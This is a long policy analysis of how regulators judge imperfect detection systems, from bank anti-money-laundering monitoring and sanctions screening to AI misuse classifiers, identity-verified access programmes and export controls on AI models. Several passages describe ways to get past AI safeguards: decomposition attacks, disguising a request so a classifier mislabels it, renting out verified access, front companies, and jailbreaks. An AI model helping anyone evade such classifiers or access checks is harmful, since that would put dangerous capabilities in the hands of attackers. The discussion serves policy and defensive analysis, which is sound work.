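By 15 April each year, the board or a senior officer must certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the system complies. The signatories also state that they have reviewed the necessary documents and taken "all steps necessary" to confirm compliance, but they do not have to report a detection rate on the form. The institution keeps the supporting records for five years.

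NYDFS relied on Part 504, among other rules, in its *Consent Order* against Paxos, a cryptocurrency company. Paxos agreed in August 2025 to pay a $26.5 million penalty and spend another $22 million on its compliance programme. Investigators had found that Paxos had significant gaps in its transaction monitoring and had failed to pass warning signs up to senior managers, according to Orrick's *NYDFS announces $48.5M settlement over anti-money laundering deficiencies* (2025).

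Failing to fix a known fault is especially risky. Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus* describes how three regulators took coordinated action against Shinhan Bank America over known shortcomings. Federal supervisors had issued orders about them in 2017 and 2022, and the bank had signed a memorandum with NYDFS in 2020.

### Sampling below the threshold

A bank can find its false positives by investigating its alerts, but it can't find its misses that way. To look for misses, testers investigate a sample of activity that fell just short of an alert, as if the software had flagged it. Banks call this below-the-line testing. In the cash example, testers might pull the files of 200 customers who made three deposits instead of four. If six of them (3%) deserve a report, and 10,000 customers made three deposits, the bank is probably missing about 300 customers who deserve one and should consider lowering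 the threshold. This method won't catch a launderer whose pattern resembles none of the bank's scenarios, because that activity doesn't come close to any threshold.

U.S. Bank ran tests of this kind. According to the US Justice Department, the bank had capped its alerts at a number its staff could handle, and its testers found that between 30% and 80% of the transactions they reviewed outside those limits warranted a suspicious activity report. The bank stopped the tests instead of raising the limits. In February 2018 it agreed to penalties totalling $613 million. The ban deleted from Part 504 was aimed at this sort of conduct, but federal authorities were still able to punish it under the general duty to run an adequate programme.

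FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau that administers the law, notes that this general duty includes independent testing. Outsiders or employees who are independent enough of the system can do the testing, but the team that set the thresholds should not judge whether they work.

### The model risk guidance that regulators replaced in 2026

In 2011, the Federal Reserve also issued general guidance on statistical models, SR 11-7, asking banks to check a model's logic, monitor its performance and compare its outputs with what later happened. In 2021, US bank supervisors published a statement on how this guidance applied to anti-money-laundering software. They stressed that the guidance was not binding and that banks did not have to duplicate tests they already ran.

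On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators withdrew both documents and issued new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps much of the method. Under it, banks should normally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need prevents that, they should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The regulators also kept "effective challenge", which means critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed.

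The new guidance has much less force than this list of good practices suggests. Supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the matching bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announces a planned request for information about banks' use of such systems. The definition of a model also excludes simple rule-based software, so a basic name filter may not count as one.

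Even the old guidance was poorly suited to crime detection. Banks can eventually check a loan default model against which borrowers failed to pay, but they often can't check a money laundering model this way because they may never learn which customers were laundering money. FinCEN wrote that it shares some of the industry's concern that such guidance may be "overly burdensome and ill-fitted to address illicit finance risks".

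### FinCEN's proposed programme rule

FinCEN made that remark in April 2026, in a proposal to rewrite the programme duty. The proposal also gives FinCEN's view that it "is not possible" in practice for an institution to detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. A programme can therefore be effective without preventing every minor misuse.

Under the proposed rule, an institution establishes a programme by giving it a reasonable design that covers the required components, and maintains it by carrying out that design "in all material respects". Once a bank has properly established a programme, regulators could take major action over poor execution only if the failure was significant or systemic. They would also have to consult FinCEN before certain supervisory actions, according to FinCEN's summary.

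FinCEN's examples of serious failures include staff who consistently ignore warnings, controls that fall behind schedule because the bank has not funded enough staff, and monitoring systems that miss "material volumes or types of transactions". FinCEN expects banks to learn of such problems from independent tests, examiners' comments, backlogs and their own employees. A bank that fails to respond reasonably to these warnings risks enforcement action.

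The higher bar would not protect a bank whose programme has an outdated design. If a bank's tests showed that a new type of customer was high-risk, but the bank kept treating those customers as low-risk, FinCEN would no longer consider the programme reasonably designed and the bank would lose the extra protection.

This was still a proposal when Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reviewed the year's third quarter in late October 2026. The Federal Reserve had published a matching proposal in July. The existing programme rules apply until regulators adopt final versions.

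### Starling Bank and TD Bank

Good software is of little use if a bank gives it the wrong list or only some of its payments. In January 2023, Starling Bank, a British online bank, discovered that its screening system had been checking customers against only a fraction of the UK sanctions list since 2017. Over that period, it grew from about 43,000 customers to 3.6 million. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined it about £29 million in 2024. The fine was also for opening more than 54,000 accounts for high-risk customers after Starling had agreed not to take on such customers.

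TD Bank's failure was much larger. The US Justice Department found that, from January 2018 to April 2024, the bank's American business left 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, without automated monitoring. The unmonitored transactions included most cheques and all domestic transfers through the network that carries most US payroll and bill payments. Managers knew about the weaknesses but limited compliance spending. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts. TD pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion to several authorities.

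Either bank's software could have scored well on an accuracy test. If TD's scenarios had caught 90% of the suspicious money in the 8% of volume they covered, and suspicious money was spread evenly across the bank, the system as a whole would have caught about 7% of it. Part 504's clauses on data sources and complete transfer address this kind of gap in coverage, and so do FinCEN's examples of serious failures.

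### The UK's tests with synthetic data

The FCA built a tool that measures misses directly by testing firms' name screening with synthetic (made-up) records. Some of the records contain names from the sanctions list, either exact or altered. The firm runs the records through its system, and the FCA compares the alerts with the answers it already knows. Ordinary customer data doesn't allow this comparison, because nobody has a complete list of the sanctioned people in it.

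The FCA used the tool in a review of more than 90 firms after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and published its findings in September 2023. Some firms had calibrated their screening well. Others had made it too sensitive, which produced more alerts than their staff could handle, or not sensitive enough, so that it missed altered names. Some relied on a vendor without understanding how the vendor had set the thresholds or how often it updated the list. The FCA described good and poor practice but did not publish a pass mark.

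These tests cover only the alterations that the FCA thought to include, and a firm that knew them could tune its filter to pass. Even so, they are the closest any of these regulators has come to measuring a detection rate for itself.

### Do regulators set an error limit?

OFAC's framework, Part 504, the 2026 model guidance and FinCEN's proposal contain no maximum false negative rate. Compliance specialists often say that regulators set no numerical limit on errors, and they are largely right, but strict liability implies a limit of zero for sanctions violations, even if OFAC enforces it gently against companies that report themselves. Specialists also say that regulators instead punish companies whose systems nobody tested, documented or repaired.

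Apple and Amazon are the clearest counterexamples to the second half. OFAC penalised them for particular prohibited transactions, and could have done so even if their testing and records had been perfect. Some large penalties also have little to do with the quality of a detection system. Morrison Foerster reports that Swedbank agreed in July 2026 to pay NYDFS $50 million for withholding information from investigators. In August, FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services for wilful violations, its second action against the firm.

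The pattern is better supported for programme duties. U.S. Bank stopped testing, Shinhan left known faults in place and TD refused to pay for coverage. But these cases are extreme and may give a misleading picture of what regulators tolerate. Most bank supervision in the United States happens in confidential examinations. An examiner could privately tell a bank that its filter misses too many altered names, and the public would never learn how many misses the examiner would have accepted.

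A bank can also set its own limit. The 2026 model guidance refers to a bank's own "established performance thresholds" and suggests that persistent results outside them may call for changes to the model. Suppose a bank promises in its written programme to investigate whenever its filter catches fewer than 95% of test names, a threshold the bank chose itself. If the filter scores 88% for six months and nobody investigates, an examiner can conclude that the bank is not following its own programme.

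## Can identity checks supply what a classifier lacks?

Like the request to find flaws in web server code, a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise could have a harmless or harmful purpose. The sender is likely to be either a vaccine researcher or someone who wants to alter the virus so that antibodies don't recognise it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses this question to argue that a filter which sees only the text has to make arbitrary choices.

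Suppose 1,000 people send the same question, word for word, and ten of them mean harm. The filter gives every copy the same score, so it either lets the ten through or blocks the other 990. Better training can't help, because the copies are identical. An attacker can exploit this by splitting a plainly harmful request into ordinary-looking questions, which Wybitul calls a decomposition attack.

Information from outside the conversation can separate some of these people. Suppose 80% of the harmless users and 10% of the harmful ones hold a biosafety certificate. A provider that answers only certificate holders will answer 792 harmless users and one harmful one, and refuse 198 harmless users and nine harmful ones. That is probably better than refusing all 990 harmless users or answering all ten harmful ones. The result depends heavily on the 10% figure, which is also the hardest to estimate,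 because a provider rarely learns which approved users were lying.

### Matching credentials to topics

Wybitul proposes that providers refuse such ambiguous requests by default and let users unlock specific topics with the relevant credentials. In his example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, an identity check unlocks protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method, and a biosafety certification unlocks material on viral surface proteins. He puts the one-time cost of a commercial identity check at under $2 per user.

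As the model writes an answer, a classifier assigns the answer to a category and the system looks up the user's credentials. If the classifier is confident and the user lacks the credential required for that category, the system refuses and tells the user which verification would unlock the answer. If the classifier is unsure, the system might let the model finish, keep a more detailed log and review the answer before the user sees it.

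The scheme therefore still depends on a misuse classifier. If an attacker disguises a virology question well enough that the classifier labels it as basic knowledge, the attacker doesn't need a certificate. As a possible remedy, Wybitul suggests storing each sensitive topic in its own module inside the model. An attacker who kept the virology module switched off to avoid detection would then lose access to the virology knowledge stored there. He describes this design as entirely theoretical.

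To estimate the burden on users, he deliberately assumes a bad case, in which every question about pathogens requires verification. That would affect about 0.85% of queries, a little over twice the share of real requests that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers refused (0.38%). A virologist would trigger the check all day but would have to do the paperwork only once.

Wybitul also argues that verification can be a strict improvement wherever a provider already refuses. Legitimate users can accept the refusal, as they do now, or verify themselves and get an answer. The argument is right about false positives, but it holds for safety only if no harmful user gets verified. Wybitul aims to deter "the overwhelming majority of adversaries", so the rest would get answers that the old filter denied them.

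He also concedes that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of parts that ordinary researchers need, so no part can be put behind a stricter check. He acknowledges, too, that some credentials are hard to get or don't exist in every country.

A larger difficulty is that an identity check establishes who someone is, and a certificate suggests that they are competent, but neither shows why they are asking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests asking applicants for a statement of intended use. Many universities already make scientists submit dual-use research plans for approval. Reviewing a plan comes closer to checking the purpose, but the user can still ask for something else after approval.

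### What a bank must know about its customer

Banks have the most developed legal standard for checking identity. The US customer identification rule (31 CFR 1020.220) requires a bank to have written, risk-based procedures that let it form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. Before opening an account for a person, the bank must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number. It must then verify enough of this information within a reasonable time, using documents such as a passport or other sources such as a credit bureau. The procedures must also cover what happens when the bank can't form that belief, including when it will refuse to open an account or will close one.

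A bank can meet this standard even if it misidentifies a customer. When regulators adopted the rule in 2003, they explained that a bank may generally rely on a government-issued document unless it shows obvious signs of fraud, and need not find out whether the government validly issued it. A bank that follows sound procedures but accepts an excellent forgery may therefore have complied with the rule. It would not have that defence if it ignored a photograph that plainly showed someone else.

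A separate rule (31 CFR 1010.230) requires banks to identify a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank must identify anyone who owns at least 25% of the company, and one person who runs it. The bank can generally rely on the company's own account of who these people are, unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on that account. If five partners own 20% each, none reaches the 25% threshold, so the bank might identify only the person who runs the company.

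Bank regulators treat verifying a customer's identity as only the first step. Banks must also check riskier customers more closely. For example, when a US bank offers private banking to a foreign client with at least $1 million, it must look into where the money came from, and it must scrutinize senior foreign political figures further. Banks must also understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship, so that they know what activity is normal and can monitor transactions for departures from it.

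An AI provider could meet a similar standard without verifying every user's identity perfectly, but it would still be strictly liable if it served a sanctioned person who got in with a forged passport.

### Who gets in now

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview, and later Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the aim was to give these organisations time to fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Glasswing restricted access to the whole model, so an outsider couldn't try to jailbreak Mythos without first getting an account with access.

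The newer programmes restrict capabilities within a model. Because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, approval changes only which requests the classifiers block. The table shows what each programme checks and what it allows once a user is approved.

| Programme | Who can apply | Main checks | What loosens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real |
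| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration-testing firms and in-house teams that attack their employer's systems | Business verification, evidence of past work, promised security controls | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Teams that test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers | In-depth review with the US government, proof of authority to test | High-risk testing of critical infrastructure |
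| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Vetting, with the US government as a partner | Professional biology research |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Government ID and device checks for individuals, a separate review for organisations | Fewer cyber refusals on GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval | Fewer cyber refusals on GPT-6 Astra, access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |

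The first three rows are the tiers of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. All three include Mythos 5.2, so a freelance bug hunter with a paid plan and a passport can apply for a version of Anthropic's most capable public model. Anthropic aims to decide on such an application within two days. Red Team Access has a two-week target for decisions and a limit of 75 users. Glasswing members are moving to Specialized Access and don't need new approval for current models.

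Much of this resembles Wybitul's scheme. Approval for cybersecurity leaves the biology classifier unchanged, so a penetration tester has no more access to virology than anyone else. Some requests, such as those for help with extortion or the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden in every tier. Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers will still block some permitted work.

Biologists have had to wait longer. In August 2026, Anthropic offered free and discounted accounts to the heads of academic and nonprofit laboratories after checking their positions (*Expanding our support for scientists*). These accounts did not exempt them from Fable's biology blocks. By then, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its life-sciences programme. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, participants get safeguards suited to professional research, while all the other safeguards stay in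 place.

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who supplied more evidence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now requires more trust for access to more capable models. It keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra for Daybreak Blue users and loosens them only for Daybreak Red users. Customers need a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, and can reach it only from internet addresses on OpenAI's list.

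Organisations that apply to OpenAI also make formal statements about themselves, which OpenAI writes into the contract. A customer that lied about its work would be in breach, which would make it easier for OpenAI to cut it off, but OpenAI would still have to detect the lie by other means.

### How approved accounts can go wrong

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one because its safeguards are looser. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key, a small device holding a credential that nobody can copy. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the identity check links a real person to the account, while the key protects the account at later logins. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic's Defense Access will also require sign-in methods that resist phishing, and will no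 longer accept API keys, the long-lived passwords that programs use to connect to the model.

These measures work against theft but do little to stop approved users from renting out their access. An approved user can sign in with the real key and type whatever a paying stranger wants. According to Anthropic, companies that copy models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts, so some customers already go to considerable trouble to hide who they are. A passport check would make it much harder to open thousands of accounts, but an attacker may need only one.

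Resale through legitimate businesses is easier to control. By default, Anthropic's approval covers only work on the customer's own systems, and a security firm needs separate approval for each service it sells. In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and give the client a finished report, so the client doesn't prompt the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model freely. A reseller could ignore these terms, and Anthropic would have to detect the violation from usage.

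Front companies are a more serious problem for the middle tier. The US Justice Department alleged in 2018 that the hacking group FIN7 had recruited hackers through Combi Security, a front company that posed as a penetration-testing business. A small testing firm that applies for Red Team Access needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates and a recent document such as a client reference. A patient criminal group could probably assemble all of that. The published checklist requires the firm's legal name, address and registration number but, unlike bank rules, doesn't require the firm to disclose who owns it.

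Real professionals can also be attackers. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that two Americans who worked in cybersecurity had pleaded guilty over ransomware attacks on US victims. In biology, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases. These cases don't establish that anyone was building a weapon, but a check on professional standing would probably have favoured some of the users.

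Nationality is especially hard to check. A passport shows a person's nationality on the day of the check, but an organisation's account may have many users. On Anthropic's Team plans, approval for Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation. An internet address shows only a rough location, which cheap software can disguise. A provider therefore can't establish the nationality of the person sending each request. This became a practical problem in June 2026, when a US order made access depend on nationality.

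Identity checks can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked those users to apply again. In its notice, OpenAI apologised for the disruption but didn't say whether the fault had let unqualified people in. Under a standard like the banks' "reasonable belief", finding and repairing the fault would count in OpenAI's favour.

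### Privacy and exclusion

Users have to submit sensitive documents to pass these checks. TechRadar reported in April 2026 that some Claude users worried about what would happen to their passports and driving licences. Anthropic says that an outside company, Persona, holds the ID and selfie, and that contracts limit its partners to using the data for verification and fraud prevention.

Leaking the link between a person's name and their history of requests may do more harm than leaking their passport scan. It could reveal which flaws a security researcher was investigating, or which pathogen a laboratory was studying before it published. Wybitul recommends privacy-preserving tools for reviewing logs, but investigators need to connect suspicious requests to a person, which is much of the reason for verifying identity.

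Verification also shuts out people who have done nothing wrong. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions and to anyone under 18, and Anthropic's cyber programme excludes free accounts. Only organisations can apply for Red Team Access, so an independent researcher can't get it, however skilled. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, Anthropic offered it only to a set of US organisations while it worked with the government to admit others.

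Some refusals depend on an applicant's country or clients. Anthropic considers whether someone might divert the capability, or whether a government could compel a company to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, but an honest firm that is refused because of its country can do little to change the decision.

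Anthropic's security products partly solve this problem. Its partners can build tools that run Mythos in the background and give the user only a defined result, such as a suggested patch. A hospital can then get help without direct access to the model. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a patch shows where the flaw is, and a skilled attacker can often work backwards from it to an exploit.

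### Should verification be the main control?

The case for putting verification first is that even an imperfect credential would help tell apart many of the people sending those 1,000 identical questions. A ban is also more effective when the banned person can't return with a new email address. Law enforcement has a name to start from, and a regulator can check identity records against a standard that banks already use. For the most dangerous capabilities, barring unverified users from the model altogether prevents them from searching for a jailbreak.

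The argument for keeping identity verification secondary is that each of its failures is worse than a classifier's. If 100 attackers each ask for 100 exploits, a classifier that misses 1% of the requests lets through about 100 exploits, roughly one per attacker. If the provider instead relies on verification alone and wrongly approves one attacker, that attacker gets all 100. The total is the same, but one well-equipped attacker may do far more damage than 100 attackers with one exploit each. However, the provider can stop the whole loss by closing one account, if somebody notices in time.

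Scale also limits verification, because most people who use a public model will never apply to a trusted-access programme. A classifier has to block any exploit requests they make without checking their identity. Verification is therefore best suited to deciding who may go beyond the public limits. It can reasonably be the main control for a model as restricted as the first Mythos, but a public model like Fable has to rely mainly on its classifier.

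Approved users still need monitoring, as bank customers do, so Anthropic normally requires data retention in its cyber programme, though it exempts some organisations for internal use. It is also developing a system in which enterprise customers store the data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. This protects confidential work, but if an employee at an approved firm misuses the looser safeguards, a colleague may be the first person to examine the alert.

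## Does export control law reach access to an AI model?

Export controls restrict sending goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries or to foreign people. The United States has two main sets of rules. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (the arms regulations) cover weapons and other military items. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most other items, including dual-use ones. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the EAR.

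Export law could apply to a model's weights (the billions of numbers it learned in training), its answers, or the use of the model, and the provider would need a different safeguard in each case. Suppose an engineer in Brazil asks a model on a server in Virginia how to reduce noise in a radar receiver, and the model answers. The answer goes to Brazil while the weights stay in Virginia, and the engineer can use the model for this question and any other.

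| What the law controls | When an export happens | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone sends the file abroad or gives it to a foreign person | Server security |
| An individual answer | The model gives controlled information to a foreign person | Misuse classifier, helped by identity checks |
| Use of a hosted model | A foreign person gets access | Identity checks |

If access itself counts as an export, the provider may need a licence for the Brazilian engineer even if a classifier blocks every harmful answer.

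### Model weights

Weights fit existing law most easily because they are a file that someone can copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says access to them is probably a release of technology. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a specific control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, but the government never enforced it. BIS removed the classification it had created for weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

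Closed weights are probably subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) even if they are on no control list. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the regulations, unlisted items that the EAR covers are classed as EAR99. Exporters can send these items to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed countries or for certain forbidden uses. Weights that a developer has posted for anyone to download generally count as published, which takes them outside the EAR.

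Any control on publishing weights would also raise a free-speech question. In the 1990s, US courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) suggests the government may have a stronger case with weights, because they instruct a computer but mean nothing to a human reader.

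A misuse classifier does nothing to protect weights. A thief who copies the file can run the model without it.

### When an answer is controlled information

The EAR define "technology" as information necessary for activities such as the development, production, use, operation or repair of an item. The information can take any form, including speech, drawings and formulae, according to DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a Defense Department page that reproduces the text. The matching term in the arms regulations is "technical data", which covers information needed to design, develop, produce or operate military items. Neither definition depends on whether a person or a model wrote the information.

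Most chatbot answers are not controlled, because much of what people ask about is not "technology" and much technology needs no licence for most destinations. Commerce's control list does include technology for developing "intrusion software", a term that covers many exploits, but it exempts exchanges meant to disclose a flaw to those responsible for fixing it. If someone asks for an exploit for the web server code, whether the answer is controlled may therefore depend on what they plan to do with it.

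The Law Reform Institute tested whether AI models produce controlled military information, and its researchers describe the work in Just Security. The institute worked with a specialist who used to assess for the State Department whether items fell under the arms regulations. They asked publicly available models from four leading US developers straightforward questions in several categories of the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of military items. Every model gave information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. The institute has not named the categories, to avoid showing others how to get around the rules.

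The test shows that models can produce such information, but not how often they do. Nobody built anything from the answers to check that they were correct, and the result rests on expert judgement rather than an official ruling. But the testers used no jailbreaks, so a determined user would probably have got more.

Anthropic's rules for classifiers concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while the Munitions List also includes military radar and aircraft. A classifier could apply these rules perfectly and still let through a controlled radar design, which makes it less surprising that plain questions were enough.

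### Information that is already public

An answer that only repeats published information is usually exempt from export controls. Under the EAR, information counts as published when the public can get it and pass it on without restriction, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website. The arms regulations have a narrower list of channels, so a web page that counts as published under the EAR may not count under them.

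Just Security gives two further reasons why this exemption doesn't cover everything a model writes. A model can combine scattered public facts into a design that nobody has published. Each answer also goes to only one person, so it is not itself a publication, even if anyone can open an account and ask.

If a provider automated the decision by searching the web for each answer, the search would wrongly clear some files that stay controlled after publication, such as a file for making a gun that someone posts online ready to load into a computer-controlled machine tool. It would also block some lawful answers, because it might miss an obscure conference paper and because the EAR separately exempt material such as patents and university course teaching.

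### Who exports the answer?

The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item abroad. Just Security argues that this is the AI provider, at least where the same company develops and runs the model. The user receives the information and so can't be its exporter. The provider has control, even if imperfect, because it decides who gets an account and which safeguards apply.

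A provider could find a counterargument in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). BIS concluded that someone who hacks into a database of controlled technology causes the release, and that the "unwitting victim" is not responsible for the theft. A jailbreak could be a similar break-in.

The comparison with hacking is weaker than it looks because a hacker takes a file that the owner meant to keep from them, whereas the provider's own system writes the answer and sends it to a customer. BIS also made an exception for an owner who put the technology in the database knowing that the hacker would unlawfully take it. A provider that had read a report of a working jailbreak and did not fix it would look less like an unwitting victim, though it would not necessarily know who would use the jailbreak.

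### Is use of a hosted model a "release"?

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 named the models rather than particular answers, so applying it to foreign people inside the United States depended on treating access as a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Under Part 734, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either in speech or writing. The arms regulations use similar wording (CustomsMobile, *§ 120.56*).

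BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. This makes it harder for the government to argue that using Fable releases the technology behind it, since users see the model's answers but never its weights, design or source code.

BIS also wrote in 2016 that the EAR do not control services as such, with two exceptions. It had taken this view of cloud computing in a 2009 advisory opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS likewise did not treat a foreign customer's remote use of software on a US server as an export, provided the customer couldn't download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

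Under the condition about licence keys, a key that lets a customer use software has had the same classification as the software since December 2024. Commerce could argue that the key a developer uses to connect to Fable is such a key. But the rule refers to an "initial export" of the software and its key, which suggests that its drafters were thinking of customers who have their own copy.

Commerce could also argue that access to a model gradually gives its technology away, because users can send the model huge numbers of questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities in this way.

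Harvard Law Review replies by comparing AI models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the compiled version that computers run. Yet giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export, because the possibility of reverse engineering does not make it a release. The Review argues that the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release either.

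This is a good answer for users inside the United States, but it helps less with users abroad because sending object code out of the country is still an export. For users abroad, the provider has to rely on the older argument that no copy of the software leaves the server. Distillation also produces a different model that behaves like the original, not a copy of its weights.

The argument from distillation is strongest against a customer who sends millions of systematic questions, and weak against an engineer who sends one. A licence requirement for every foreign person applies equally to both, but a classifier that looks for copying, as one of Fable's does, could help tell them apart.

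The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that each answer could itself be controlled technology. This avoids the dispute over release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But the government would have to specify which controlled items the answers help to develop, and the June order did not. Users also have, at most, potential access to answers the model hasn't written yet. This theory leaves the most room for a classifier of those available, because the provider could keep serving foreign users and withhold only the controlled answers.

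One of the two exceptions for services does not use the word "release". Americans and American companies need a licence to support the development of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, among other activities. Bullock and colleagues note that support includes any service "you know may assist or benefit" one of these activities. A hosted model could come under this rule even if it is a service, but only if the provider has that knowledge.

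### What Commerce expects of an exporter

Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids the facts. BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance therefore lists red flags, which are signs that a sale may be headed for a forbidden use or user, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. An exporter who notices a red flag should resolve it before going ahead. One chip rule added eight red flags, according to Squire Patton Boggs, and by April 2026 there were at least 26.

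A bakery may have good reasons to use a language model, but questions from it about uranium centrifuges would be a red flag. A classifier could detect such questions, but its alert would be evidence of what the provider knew. BIS can also remove any doubt about what a provider knows by sending it an "is informed" letter, as it did to the chip maker Nvidia in August 2022.

BIS's guidelines for an export compliance programme have eight elements: management commitment, risk assessment, export authorization, record-keeping, training, audits, the handling of violations, and an up-to-date written manual. Authorization involves determining what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A misuse classifier could contribute to that step and supply records for several others, but it would be only part of a programme.

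A good compliance programme reduces the penalty but does not excuse the violation, much as under OFAC's rules. The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Under its penalty guidelines, BIS considers how good the programme was when the violation happened, and whether it uncovered the problem and so prevented more violations. A provider whose log reviews found a leak within a day would have a better case for a lower penalty than one that learned of the leak from press reports.

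AI companies also have to consider their own staff, because models inside a laboratory may be more capable than the public versions and may lack their safeguards. A foreign employee could receive controlled information by asking one of these models for it. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence companies already use. A plan for an AI laboratory would combine logs of internal use, staff screening, physical and computer security, training and regular audits.

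Part 734 shows how detailed such screening can be. A foreign company that lawfully holds US technology can share it with employees of other nationalities without a further licence if it meets certain conditions. One way to meet them involves screening those employees for close ties to countries under a US arms embargo, such as regular travel there or a salary from there. The company must keep the screening records for at least five years and show them to BIS on request. A company can screen in this detail because it knows its employees, whereas an AI provider may know little more about a customer than an email address and a payment card.

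### Where the EAR already accept automated checks

Part 734's rule for encryption software comes close to treating an imperfect filter as legally adequate. Offering some types of encryption software for download abroad counts as an export unless the provider takes "precautions adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer".

For some products, the rule specifies the precautions. An automated system may check whether the requester's internet address belongs to a foreign government, for example because it ends in ".mil". The system must also warn recipients that the software is controlled and have them confirm that it is not for a government user.

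A foreign official could defeat all of these precautions by using a home computer and lying on the form, yet the rule sets no minimum detection rate. It also does more than reduce penalties, because merely offering the software online with adequate precautions does not count as an export.

The precedent covers only products that exporters can already send to many private customers abroad, so a miss does less harm than a leaked missile design would. But it shows that export regulators can define an adequate control by the steps a company takes.

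### What a classifier could and could not decide

Deciding whether information is controlled typically takes an expert hours, according to Just Security. Developers could train a classifier to recognise answers about missile guidance or semiconductor manufacturing, block the clearest cases and send doubtful ones to specialists. Users would have to wait for the specialist's decision, so this would work better for a few dangerous subjects than for everything on the control lists.

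A classifier can't determine a user's nationality, and checking a passport isn't always enough either. Deemed export rules use a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an Iranian who later became a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* adds that US permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, are exempt. A French engineer with a US green card could therefore fail a simple passport check and still be entitled to receive the model's answer.

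Suppose a model with no safeguards would give 200 controlled answers a day, 50 of them to people for whom the provider needs a licence. A classifier that catches 90% of controlled answers would block 45 of those 50, along with 135 answers that the provider could lawfully have given. The provider could release the 135 by adding a reliable nationality check for the answers that the classifier catches. The other five answers that need a licence would still get through, because the classifier never identified them as controlled. If each is a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $1.9 million a day, although BIS would be unlikely to seek anything close to that.

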